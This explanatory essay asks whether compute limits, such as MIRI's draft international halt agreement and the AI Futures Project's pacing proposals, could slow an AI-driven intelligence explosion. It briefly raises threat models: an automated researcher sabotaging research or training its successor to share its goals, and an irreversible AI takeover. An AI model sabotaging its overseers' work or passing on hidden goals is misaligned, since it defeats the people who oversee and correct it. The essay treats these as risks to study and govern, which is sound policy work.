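# Can Compute Policy Slow an Intelligence Explosion Before AI Surpasses Human AI Researchers?

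## What computing power does in AI research, and where automation stands

An intelligence explosion is an acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that compresses years of advances into months or less, because AI systems do the research that improves AI. The idea is sixty years old, but it became a practical concern when the frontier AI companies (the few firms that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) began to hand their programming and part of their research to those systems. Some researchers expect this to lead within a few years to a superhuman AI researcher, an AI system that does all AI research work better than the best human researchers.

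Compute policy is one proposed way to slow an intelligence explosion. Compute is the computing power that companies use to build, test and run AI systems. It comes from specialised chips in large data centres, which a government can count and restrict more easily than it can restrict ideas. The proposals differ in what they would limit and when. Some people would cap compute before AI systems take over AI research, while others would wait until the danger is greatest. Critics doubt that a limit would work, or that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. Much of this disagreement stems from different views of what compute does in a research laboratory.

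The British statistician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion in 1965. He reasoned that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines, and that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His argument contained no quantities. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object that an explosion may not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if research runs short of something other than intelligence. They credit Tom Davidson, who worked on the subject at the funder Open Philanthropy, with an early formal model of the process in 2023. His "compute-centric" framework tied the share of work that AI can take over to the compute behind the AI.

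### Training runs, experiments and AI workers

Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, can perform about 10^15 (a million billion) of them per second at its peak. Companies use chips of many makes and ages, so analysts express their combined capacity in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic had about 1.2 million, give or take several hundred thousand each.

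A company trains a model by running vast quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. For the training of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, Epoch AI uses a range of 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At 30% of peak speed, a single H100 would need more than a thousand years to reach the low end of that range, and ten thousand H100s would need about 39 days. Inference is running the trained model to answer a customer's question or to write and test code. One answer takes very little computation, but every use of the model requires more.

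More compute speeds up AI research by allowing larger training runs, more experiments, and more copies of AI systems working as researchers.

A larger training run yields a more capable model, which is more useful to the people or models developing its successor. Better methods can have the same effect as more chips. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so if it triples, a third of the compute suffices. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company trains its next model with 4 times the compute and methods that are 3 times as efficient, it has 12 times the effective compute, and the model should perform about as well as one trained by the old methods with 12 times the physical compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought,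 estimates that GPT-4 had between 100,000 and a million times the effective training compute of GPT-2. OpenAI had released GPT-2 about four years earlier, and it wrote grammatical but mostly meaningless text.

The multiplication treats compute and efficiency as independent, and they may not be. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the example of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, which brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute. A company with few chips might therefore never get the full factor of 3, so a limit on compute could reduce its efficiency as well as its FLOP.

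AI companies use most of their research compute for work that comes before the training runs that produce released models. They try out ideas at small and medium scale (the compute for this is called experimental compute), generate artificial training data, and train models that they never release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only around $500 million, or 10%, going to final training runs and the rest to experiments and other preparatory work.

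That split is an estimate from partial information. Press reports put OpenAI's spending at $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute. The research figure was spread over several years for accounting purposes, so Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two and doubled it. It added the result to the training figure because nobody outside OpenAI knows where the company draws the line between training and research. It then estimated the cost of the final runs separately, using the probable size of the chip cluster and the length of the run for GPT-4.5, and FLOP estimates for the other models. The investor documents behind the spending figures dated from September 2024, so they included projections for the last months of the year.

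Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, have since provided a check, because they had to disclose their research spending when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared those disclosures with the probable cost of the models the companies had released. Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% in Denain and Wu's figure for OpenAI. MiniMax's share is uncertain because a single video model accounts for about 40% of its training total. OpenAI's research budget was more than twenty times the size of either of the others, yet final runs were the smaller part of spending at all three companies. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, between jobs or after a failure, so their share of the FLOP actually performed is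 probably somewhat lower than their share of spending.

A training-compute threshold is a legal limit or reporting trigger based on the FLOP used to train a model, so it applies to the large final run. A company could stay below it and keep spending most of its research compute as before. Denain and Wu add that a competitor who learns from the leader which ideas work can skip much of the exploration and reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost.

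Running AI systems as research workers is the newest of the three uses. Once a company has trained a capable system, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson gave a toy calculation for an AI system able to do all the work of an AI researcher. The chips used to train such a system could then run it at about 40 million forward passes a second, where a forward pass is one complete run through the model's calculations. Even if a copy needed a thousand passes to match one second of a human expert's work, the chips would equal 40,000 experts working around the clock. The leading laboratories at the time had hundreds of people advancing their best systems.

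Chan and colleagues use newer data and get larger numbers. They estimate that OpenAI's inference compute can generate around 10^13 tokens, or short fragments of text, a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researcher-days of work per day, and they give a range of 2 million to 200 million. They assume that an AI system of expert quality would need no more compute to run than today's systems, and they count all of OpenAI's inference capacity, including what now serves customers. The calculation also doesn't cover what so many researchers would do if they had to share the same chips for their experiments.

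These uses compete with one another, and with paying customers, for the same hardware. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and development and inference for its products. The research share is higher at Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the company's stock-market filing that at least 66% of its nearly $9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic describes its compute in the filing as a single resource that all workloads share, and it does not disclose how it decides the split.

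AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario of rapid automation, estimates how a leading company would divide its compute once AI systems did most of the research. It assigns only 5 to 10% to running the AI researchers themselves, 35% to their experiments, and 20% to generating training data. If that is roughly right, a company under a compute limit could keep its whole AI workforce and would first run short of compute for experiments. A limit on one use would also free chips for the others, unless total compute were limited too.

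### Feedback through software, chips and revenue

AI systems can speed up their own improvement by several routes, and a limit on compute meets each of them at a different place.

The software loop needs no new hardware. AI systems find a more efficient training method, better data or faster code, which makes the next system more capable or cheaper to run. The company then sets that system to work on the next improvement. Chan and colleagues concentrate on this loop because a company can put an improved system back into research almost immediately. A software intelligence explosion is an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips.

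In the chip-design loop, AI systems help engineers design better chips, which are then used to train and run better AI systems. AI already assists with chip design. But each cycle also requires manufacturing and construction, which typically take years, so this loop is unlikely to determine the pace of AI progress in the short run.

The revenue loop would operate even if AI systems contributed nothing to research. Better models attract customers, the customers' money buys chips, and the chips produce better models. Anthropic is the clearest current case. Its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to figures Tom's Hardware took from the filing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026,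 compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest laboratories are planning construction far beyond their current profits, so the loop also depends on investors' expectations of future revenue.

A limit on how much compute a company may acquire acts directly on the revenue loop, where the company uses revenue to buy chips. It also acts on the chip-design loop, where new designs become installed machines, but its effect there depends on the unit of measurement. If the law counted chips, a company could still gain compute by installing better ones. A limit measured in FLOP or H100-equivalents would prevent this.

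The software loop has no such point, because it involves no purchase that a regulator could refuse. A freeze on new chips would leave OpenAI with the more than one million H100-equivalents it already runs. Compute policy can affect this loop only by limiting or reducing the compute available for experiments and AI workers. Whether this slows the loop depends on how much research needs that compute.

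Cunningham and colleagues model AI capability, experimental compute and inference compute as separate inputs into the discovery of better algorithms. They measure each link in a feedback loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%, and multiply the links to get the strength of the loop. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency raises AI capability by 0.5%, and that a 1% rise in capability speeds up algorithmic discovery by 0.8%. The loop then has a strength of 0.4. If extra AI researchers achieve little without extra experiments, the 0.8 will fall as the workforce grows on a fixed stock of chips, weakening the whole loop. But the 0.8 holds if they can make up for missing experiments by designing better ones, or by learning more from experiments that use little compute. In that case, a limit on new chips would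 do little to stop a software intelligence explosion.

So the same limit could slow AI progress a lot if that progress still depends on compute growing several-fold each year, as it has until now, but only a little if it comes mainly from automated research. Timing matters because, while people still do the essential research and companies still rely on larger training runs, the limit acts on feedback loops it can affect directly. How long that lasts depends partly on how far automation has already gone.

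### How far automation had gone by November 2026

No company had publicly shown a superhuman AI researcher by then. Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish the most about their own automation, both described systems that people still supervised.

AI systems have taken over coding more completely than any other part of AI research. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But research also involves choosing what to investigate, designing experiments, and noticing when a result is wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a separate measure for this broader work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic rates pieces of AI research and development on an automation scale that Epoch AI devised, and reports what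 share of the work its model Claude "leads".

By that measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from 1% in March. "Leads" means that the model completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. For more than 90% of the work, including that 26%, Claude at least did large parts under close human direction. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude was not operating fully autonomously in any subset of the work the company had measured. Claude was still running in large numbers, with about 30,000 AI agents at any one time on the company's main internal platform, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*.

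*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) observes that a person can supervise and approve work, in the sense of that definition, without understanding it. It quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he would "barely look at raw code anymore". When the human share of the work falls, people may be keeping the difficult judgements and delegating the rest, or they may be approving work they no longer understand. Anthropic's measure does not distinguish between these two situations.

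In the same month, OpenAI said in a post entitled *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still directed the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported from OpenAI's figures that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention. OpenAI's target for a full automated AI researcher is March 2028.

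An intern of this kind is well short of a superhuman AI researcher, which must be better than the best people at all of the work. AI systems have already passed human experts at some research tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a safety research problem on which AI systems autonomously produced better solutions, and situations in which AI systems predicted more accurately which research ideas would succeed. Chan and colleagues also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. These failures may matter more to the economics of automation than the successes, because a research project can stall on the one step that still needs a person.

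All of these figures come from companies measuring themselves. The companies chose what to count as research and which results to publish, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind its 26%. They also have reasons to want both high and low figures, since a high figure may impress investors but may also invite regulation.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, conducted the one outside examination. It spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data on models, compute and staffing and interviewing roughly 15 employees. Its findings broadly support the company's description. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people remained in control of the research and used AI mostly as an assistant, with "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".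 METR also concluded, with wide uncertainty, that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace and that AI assistance accounted for most of the speedup.

METR gave much less weight to employees' self-reports. In informal polls on the company's chat system, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and one person's speed is not the speed of the company. The gap between 12 and two is a reason to be cautious about self-reports of any kind.

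Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Readers outside the company have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the assessment.

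METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It differs on Anthropic's early warning threshold for the risks of automated research, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

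## The case for capping computing power before AI research is automated

If Anthropic's models have crossed that warning threshold, little time may remain to act before AI systems take over AI research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wants governments to limit compute before that happens. In November 2025, its governance team published a draft agreement for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The halt might last for decades.

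The team believes that a superintelligence built by a company with present methods would probably lead to human extinction, because nobody knows how to make it pursue goals compatible with human survival (the alignment problem). Governments could support a halt without sharing this belief. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, and that it would also give states time to prepare for mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful models.

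### Why restraint is easier before the model exists

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. They are expensive, few factories can make them, and a data centre that holds 100,000 of them is hard to hide. A finished model is a file, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it on a small fraction of the hardware used to train it. If the developer has published the file, nobody can recall it. A government can prevent a training run by monitoring a limited number of large facilities, but to prevent misuse of an existing model, it may have to monitor a great many smaller machines.

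Inspectors can also recognise training more easily than dangerous inference. With the algorithms of 2025, chips that train a model together must exchange data much faster than chips that only run one. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could use this difference, because a data centre with slow cables between its chips could still serve customers but could not train new models. Inspectors have no similarly simple way to distinguish a model that writes software for a bank from one that is looking for a better training algorithm.

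A model able to do AI research would make a limit on computing power harder to enforce and less effective. Governments would have to control inference as well as training, which requires more invasive measures. The model could also discover more efficient algorithms, making up for the chips lost to the limit. Because nobody can predict which training run will produce such a model, governments cannot plan to stop at the run before it.

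This argument is most convincing for models that leak or that developers publish, and weaker for a software intelligence explosion inside a large company. One automated researcher needs few chips, but tens of thousands of automated researchers and their experiments would fill a large data centre, which a government could find as easily as it finds a training run. It would be harder to establish what the chips were doing. The case for acting early therefore depends more on the difficulty of inspecting inference than on how few chips it needs.

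The case for a cap also depends on whether there is still time to act early. Scher and colleagues wrote that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough that running them would bring superintelligence much closer. A year later, METR's assessment suggested that AI assistance was already speeding up progress at Anthropic. If that is right, an agreement signed now could no longer rely on training limits alone. The draft agreement would let inspectors check monitored chips for prohibited research, but Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how difficult this would be.

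### The agreement step by step

An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body under it would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit at once, for up to thirty days. The rules for a training run depend on its size:

| Training compute | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
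|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of a model older than the agreement | Ban | More than ten weeks |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | More than two years |

For a run in the monitored range, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and a FLOP estimate, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying capabilities, and could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

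The lower limit for older models closes a loophole, because post-training (further training after a model has learned from its main body of data) can make them much more capable. By the team's count, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published many of them. The coalition could not stop people from using these models, but it could stop anyone from making large changes to them.

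The agreement also defines a training run broadly enough to include experiments that adjust a model's internal numbers. Any such experiment above 10^22 FLOP would therefore need approval, including exploratory work that an ordinary training-compute threshold would not cover.

To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Each state would have 120 days to locate every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, enter it in a register and bring it into a facility that inspectors can visit. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do.

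Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The 16-chip threshold also fits the training limits, since someone who hid 16 chips would need two years to reach the level at which training is banned. In a post on its choice of thresholds, MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters this small.

The coalition would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the Executive Council could cap the number produced each year. This is feasible because the supply chain depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the most advanced machines TSMC needs. If inspectors could not verify what the chips in a facility were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

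### Why the limits lie far below the frontier

A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and GPT-4o took at least 10^25. A commenter on MIRI's post pointed out that the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP and that California's law on frontier models starts at 10^26. Those laws impose duties on developers who exceed their thresholds, whereas MIRI would prohibit training above its limit.

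MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists, and by then it may be impossible to contain. A developer can estimate a model's training FLOP in advance, but nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to produce a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. Companies can use small experiments to forecast how accurately a larger model will predict text, but they cannot reliably predict from that accuracy how well the model will do research. The forecasts also assume fixed algorithms and data, and both are improving rapidly.

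MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. It expects the dangerous level of capability to lie somewhere above current frontier models, but does not know how far above, so it wants new models to stay below the frontier. MIRI also allows for a delay of one to two years between the proposal and the agreement coming into force. It uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a training run of 10^24 FLOP would by then match one of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of writing, roughly the scale of DeepSeek-R1.

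Even so, MIRI calls its limit a gamble that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough for superintelligence with the algorithms that exist when the agreement begins. Not knowing where the danger starts is a reason for a low limit, but it could also justify 10^23 FLOP. The team chose a higher figure partly because a limit set too low would give up a great deal of benefit. Models that companies have already trained with far more compute would also remain available for research, so the limit would prevent better successors but would not return AI to an earlier level.

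### Why the agreement also restricts research

A compute cap would leave developers free to improve their methods. If those improvements cut the compute needed for training by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s could then train it in a week, and the developer would not have to tell anyone. Eventually a consumer's computer might be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

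Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress. A comparable discovery during the halt, or an approach to AI that does not depend on large amounts of compute, could make the thresholds obsolete with little warning.

Developers made the threefold yearly gains while their compute was growing, so a cap might slow those gains. But a fixed cap would still become less effective over time unless methods stopped improving.

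The agreement would therefore restrict research on making general-purpose AI more capable or more efficient to train, on spreading training across many sites, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. A division of the technical body would decide which research states must monitor and which they must prohibit. People in member states could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

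Inspectors would enforce these rules mainly by keeping track of people. The team estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations, while whistleblowers could report secret projects. These methods would work poorly once AI systems could do the research, because a secret project would need few people who might reveal it. MIRI likewise expects research restrictions to become harder to verify if the ability to do AI research spreads. This loss of oversight is a stronger reason to act before automation than the fact that inference needs few chips.

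The restrictions on research are also the part of the agreement that is hardest to reconcile with a free society. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" and justify these only by the danger. Their main American precedent is a 1946 law that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and the law's constitutionality remains unresolved. The draft also leaves much of the boundary between restricted and permitted research undecided. A better method for training a medical model might work equally well for a general one, and the technical body would have to decide such cases one by one.

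### Two other designs

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed banning the development of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and requiring developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP to follow safety regulations. In a companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Akash Wasil recommended that the United States and the United Kingdom begin with national caps, followed by a treaty with a multinational body to enforce a global cap.

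Miotti's treaty does not restrict research into better algorithms. Its members would meet at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expects them to lower as methods improve. To keep capability constant while methods improve threefold a year, they would have to cut the cap to a third each year, which would bring it to about 10^22 FLOP after four years. Inspectors would then have to look for ever smaller groups of chips, which is the problem MIRI wants to avoid by restricting research. The treaty also prohibits developing, possessing or using systems above the cap. Taken literally, it would now require states to withdraw dozens of models from use, including some that anyone can download. MIRI considers withdrawal impossible for published models.

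Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty that would let AI development above a compute threshold continue under supervision. Developers above the threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

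This would require far less sacrifice than a halt, and states could start with existing institutions. But it depends on tests that are not yet good enough for such decisions. Scholefield and colleagues themselves report that nobody knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive, and they quote the British institute's statement that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A test's warning can also be ambiguous, since a model that answers difficult biology questions may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. Auditors would often have to choose between stopping a valuable project on weak evidence and letting it continue.

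Scholefield and colleagues suggest that evaluators could look for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to develop AI, so auditors could in principle pause a company whose model was about to automate research. But they would have to recognise the danger in time, and until they did, the treaty would slow research very little. The treaty might be more useful as a step towards a stricter agreement. MIRI itself expects states to begin with modest measures, such as tracking chips and notifying one another of major training runs, and to agree on binding limits later.

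### How the halt would end

Critics object that MIRI's agreement has no exit plan. If nobody can say what would end the halt, states may refuse to begin it, or may be unable to end it after the danger has passed.

Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, expert consensus that the methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. They leave the details open because they do not know how difficult alignment will be. They say a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement adds a review conference every three years. Fundamental changes would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, so either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in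 force on its own.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines earlier treaties on weapons and the environment, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. None of them specifies criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly set out what happens if a state wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal. By comparison, MIRI's draft is unusually explicit about when it would end. But vagueness about the end matters more in a treaty on AI, because states expect large economic benefits from AI and would lose some of them with every year of unnecessary delay.

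MIRI's conditions would also be hard to apply. Finke rates progress in safety as the condition that best tracks the real risk, but gives it only a medium score for verifiability. Governments might disagree with an expert council about which risks count or how cautious to be. And if the halt could end only once particular states had joined a global project, any one of them could prolong it by staying out.

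Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. States might find a fixed term easier to sign, but it postpones the decision about how to lift the limit. Finke also recognises that developers who expect the agreement to expire can spend its last years preparing to expand. The exit-plan objection therefore identifies a gap in MIRI's proposal, but a deadline would not fill it.

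### Countries outside the agreement

A halt could also fail if other countries kept developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. MIRI accepts, in a post on this objection, that a partial halt would slow the most cautious countries while reckless ones continued. Researchers might also move to countries that had not joined the halt. Better algorithms developed there could eventually cancel the halting countries' advantage in chips, although MIRI expects this to take many years.

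The coalition would deny AI chips to outsiders. If the United States, China and their close allies all belonged, no other country could realistically make state-of-the-art AI hardware, and the chips that outsiders already had would wear out or become obsolete. Members would gain access to the coalition's computing clusters for permitted uses, while countries that stayed out would face export controls and bans on importing their AI services. If a state still pursued superintelligence, members could escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and, in an extreme case, to destroying its data centres.

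This is a good answer for countries that depend on American or Chinese technology, which is nearly all of them. It fails if either the United States or China refuses to join, and the team acknowledged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

The nuclear precedent is less reassuring than MIRI suggests. Its post cites North Korea as an example of how the world can respond to a state that pursues a dangerous technology, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence must not appear anywhere "even once", and the nuclear treaties did not meet that standard. The coalition would therefore have to be willing to use force, perhaps against a state with nuclear weapons.

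Members would also have to trust this enforcement enough to give up the option of racing. MIRI would require a state that wanted to leave to give twelve months' notice and meanwhile help the coalition remove that state's capacity to build superintelligence. Finke proposes four months, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long and members should have time to stay ahead of an outsider that starts building one. Under MIRI's terms, a member that saw such a project could not lawfully build its own in time. The longer notice makes a sudden rush out of the agreement less likely, but it may discourage states from signing. Finke's terms would be easier to accept, but they would allow the whole agreement to collapse within four months.

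## The case for slowing automated AI research at the critical stage

MIRI's halt would require nearly every country to hold back for decades. Because other researchers expect to get far less delay, perhaps a year or two, they would save most of it for around the point when AI systems take over AI research. Governments and companies would build the means of slowing down now but apply them fully only when that point is near.

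Pacing means deliberately delaying the date at which companies develop AI systems above a given capability. How long the United States could do this alone depends on its lead over China. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027, puts that lead at four to eight months. It estimates that Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of Chinese progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms discovered in America. That estimate is a judgement, and MIRI's was shorter, but on either one the United States could delay only briefly without losing its lead.

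### When a month of delay is worth most

Felipe Calero bases his argument for waiting in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* on what he calls a critical window, the range of capability just below the level at which AI systems become dangerous, where preparation does the most good. In this window, safety researchers can experiment on systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones and use them for part of the safety work, and governments have better evidence of the risks. Any earlier, everyone has to guess what the dangerous systems will be like.

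Suppose AI would take twelve months to pass through the window at full speed. A six-month pause that ends before the window opens only postpones those twelve months. It may also shorten them, because chips and methods improve during the pause and companies can exploit both when it ends (the overhang problem). If a government instead halved the speed of progress throughout the window, the twelve months would become twenty-four. Calero therefore thinks the six-month pause on the largest training runs that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023 would have come too early.

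The AI Futures Project makes a similar complaint about some of its own proposals. A constant limit on research compute causes most of its delay while AI capabilities are still fairly low. The team would rather have that extra time later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and more capable AI systems can help with alignment.

But a government that plans to act later may change its mind. Companies may also pass more dangerous milestones while officials are still debating whether AI has reached an earlier one. American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined state, so if they race to the critical stage, China could steal the same models soon afterwards. Slower progress would leave time to improve security, and regulators would get better at pacing AI development by practicing early.

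Spending longer in the window also has risks. The longer a nearly dangerous model exists, the more chances people have to steal or misuse it, and Calero accepts that a slowdown could do net harm if nobody used it to prepare. Preparation at one level of capability may also bring diminishing returns, until researchers can learn more only from better models.

Calero would still prefer a complete pause if harm rises abruptly with capability, if preparation is not much more productive near the danger than earlier, if there are no good leading indicators, or if preparation takes longer than a slowdown would allow. MIRI, which argues for a halt, assumes that the danger will come abruptly and without reliable warning, and that alignment may take decades of work. So the choice between an early halt and a late slowdown depends largely on whether anyone can tell that the critical stage is approaching,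 and on how much work remains when it arrives.

The AI Futures Project would begin aggressive pacing at roughly the "Automated Coder" milestone, when companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Some think aggressive pacing would already be clearly good, while others consider it neutral or only weakly good. They all want to try moderate pacing immediately.

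### Four ways to pace American companies

The team worked out its proposals for the United States in less than a week and presents them as tentative. The simplest is a temporary pause during which each company would have to use all its compute on inference for outside customers, leaving none for training or experiments. The team believes the government could order this today with almost no preparation. The pause would be imperfect, since engineers could still find more efficient ways to run existing models, and a company that anticipated the pause could generate training data beforehand.

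A more lasting rule would set fixed shares for how each company uses its compute. For example, at least 70% might go to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Since OpenAI and Anthropic have been devoting half or more of their compute to research and development, this would cut their compute for capabilities research roughly tenfold or more, not counting what they already use for safety. However, the amount of compute allowed under the 5% share would rise with the company's total. If that total grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has, growth would cancel a tenfold cut in about twenty months unless the government lowered the share.

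Auditors with extensive access to each company's internal systems would check how it used its chips. Each company would also have to agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data. Otherwise, a customer could run part of the research on its share of the compute and send the results back to the company.

Safety research is harder to audit because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. The team would therefore have companies publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety share, except for sensitive details such as a model's architecture. A company that used this compute to improve its models would bear the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies may not want to use their best methods in experiments they have to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant. The team would start with a share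 of about 5% and raise it once the rules seemed to work.

The government could restrict which AI systems do the research instead of fixing shares. The team suggests that companies be allowed to do this research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. When progress is slow, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest one, so the rule would slow research only a little. During an intelligence explosion, the older model would be far behind, so the rule would slow research much more. People who doubt that an explosion is coming might accept the rule, since they would expect it to rarely matter. The rule would also delay the point at which a model can sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. Auditors would have to judge whether a model's activity counts as AI research, which the team thinks they could learn to do.

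In the long run, the team would prefer to limit risk directly. Independent assessors inside each company would estimate the probability that its work over an upcoming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would cap that probability. A company with strong evidence of safety could continue quickly, and one that chose a safer but less efficient design would get credit for it.

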